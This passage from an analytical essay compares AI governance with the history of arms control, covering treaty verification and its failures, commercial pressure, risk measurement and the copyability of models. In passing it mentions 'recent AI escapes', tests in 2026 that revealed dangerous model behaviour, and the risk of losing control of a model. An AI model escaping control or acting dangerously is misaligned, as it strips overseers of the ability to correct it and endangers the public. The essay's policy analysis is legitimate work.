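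| START treaties on US and Russian nuclear arms | Inspections, satellite monitoring and data exchange | Russia stopped inspections and suspended its participation in 2023 |
| Chemical weapons inspectorate (OPCW) | Inspect at short notice, without a right of refusal | Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement on arms exports | Agree lists of goods to control, by consensus | Russia blocked updates to the lists |
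| Biological Weapons Convention | Exchange information, without inspections | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |

Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement would need strong verification. The comparison between chemical and biological weapons supports this conclusion, although inspections did not expose Iran's secret work at first and could not make Syria comply. These failures don't show how often states cheat, because the researchers looked specifically for examples of non-compliance. The failures do suggest that great powers are especially hard to hold to an agreement. Russia used its Security Council veto to protect Syria, and when the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, nobody could make it return.

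Such agreements can also take a long time. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* notes that governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 but the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only in 1970, after a series of incidents and near misses. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), LaRoche and Panda argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. In some of the older cases, domestic measures came first. Nixon gave up germ weapons before the 1972 treaty, and the United States fitted coded locks to nuclear weapons before it agreed with the Soviet Union in 1971 to maintain safeguards.

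### Where AI differs from pathogens and warheads

Commercial value is the clearest reason to expect less restraint with AI. Nobody could sell a germ weapon to the public, and the disputed virus experiments earn their funders little, but AI attracts huge private investment and is useful in almost every industry. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that this difference is so fundamental that nuclear policy is a poor model for AI. Restraining AI could mean giving up economic growth as well as military power, so a government would probably be less willing to do it than Nixon was to give up germ weapons.

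AI's dangers are also harder to measure. Warhead designers could test whether an explosion at one point would produce a nuclear yield, and Lipsitch and Fouchier could at least argue over infection rates. AI developers have no accepted way to calculate the chance of losing control of a new model, so AI lacks one of the conditions that helped precautions come early. On the other hand, developers can test a model thousands of times, which nobody could do with a bomber crash. The tests of 2026 revealed dangerous behaviour before it had killed anyone.

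Evidence from tests may not move the public, however. A *Foreign Affairs* essay, republished in Russian by Minval Politika, argues that AI has not had its equivalent of Hiroshima and that recent AI escapes are too far from most people's experience to create lasting political pressure. The American polls and elections of November 2026 give some reason to doubt this, since most voters already want safety rules.

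Late precautions are less useful when the dangerous thing can be copied. *Norocul se poate epuiza*, Digi24's Romanian account of the same essay, points out that people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models. A warhead can't reproduce, and whoever steals a pathogen still needs the skill to grow it. A government that waited for the first AI disaster, as governments often did in the older cases, might find the model already on computers in several countries. The same danger could encourage early action against theft, which security agencies understand well, but preventing theft would not make the model itself any safer.

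The pace of AI development supports the same conclusion. Sixteen years passed between the Goldsboro crash and the first American weapon with strong and weak links. AI companies replace their best models within months, so a rule that took that long would arrive after the systems it was written for had gone out of use. But AI systems can also be fixed faster. The military keeps a warhead for decades and must take it apart to fix it, whereas Anthropic built a new filter for Fable 5 less than three weeks after the government restricted the model.

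Governments could be more careful with AI than they were with their weapons programmes, mainly because private companies own the AI projects. The officials who ran the weapons programmes had to restrain themselves, whereas officials overseeing AI can restrain a company and leave it to pay most of the cost, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026. Officials may know less than the company, and companies can lobby against rules, but officials don't have to admit that their own project is dangerous. A state-run AGI project would remove this advantage, and the records of Detrick, Sverdlovsk and the nuclear arsenal would then predict the government's conduct better than its treatment of private companies would.
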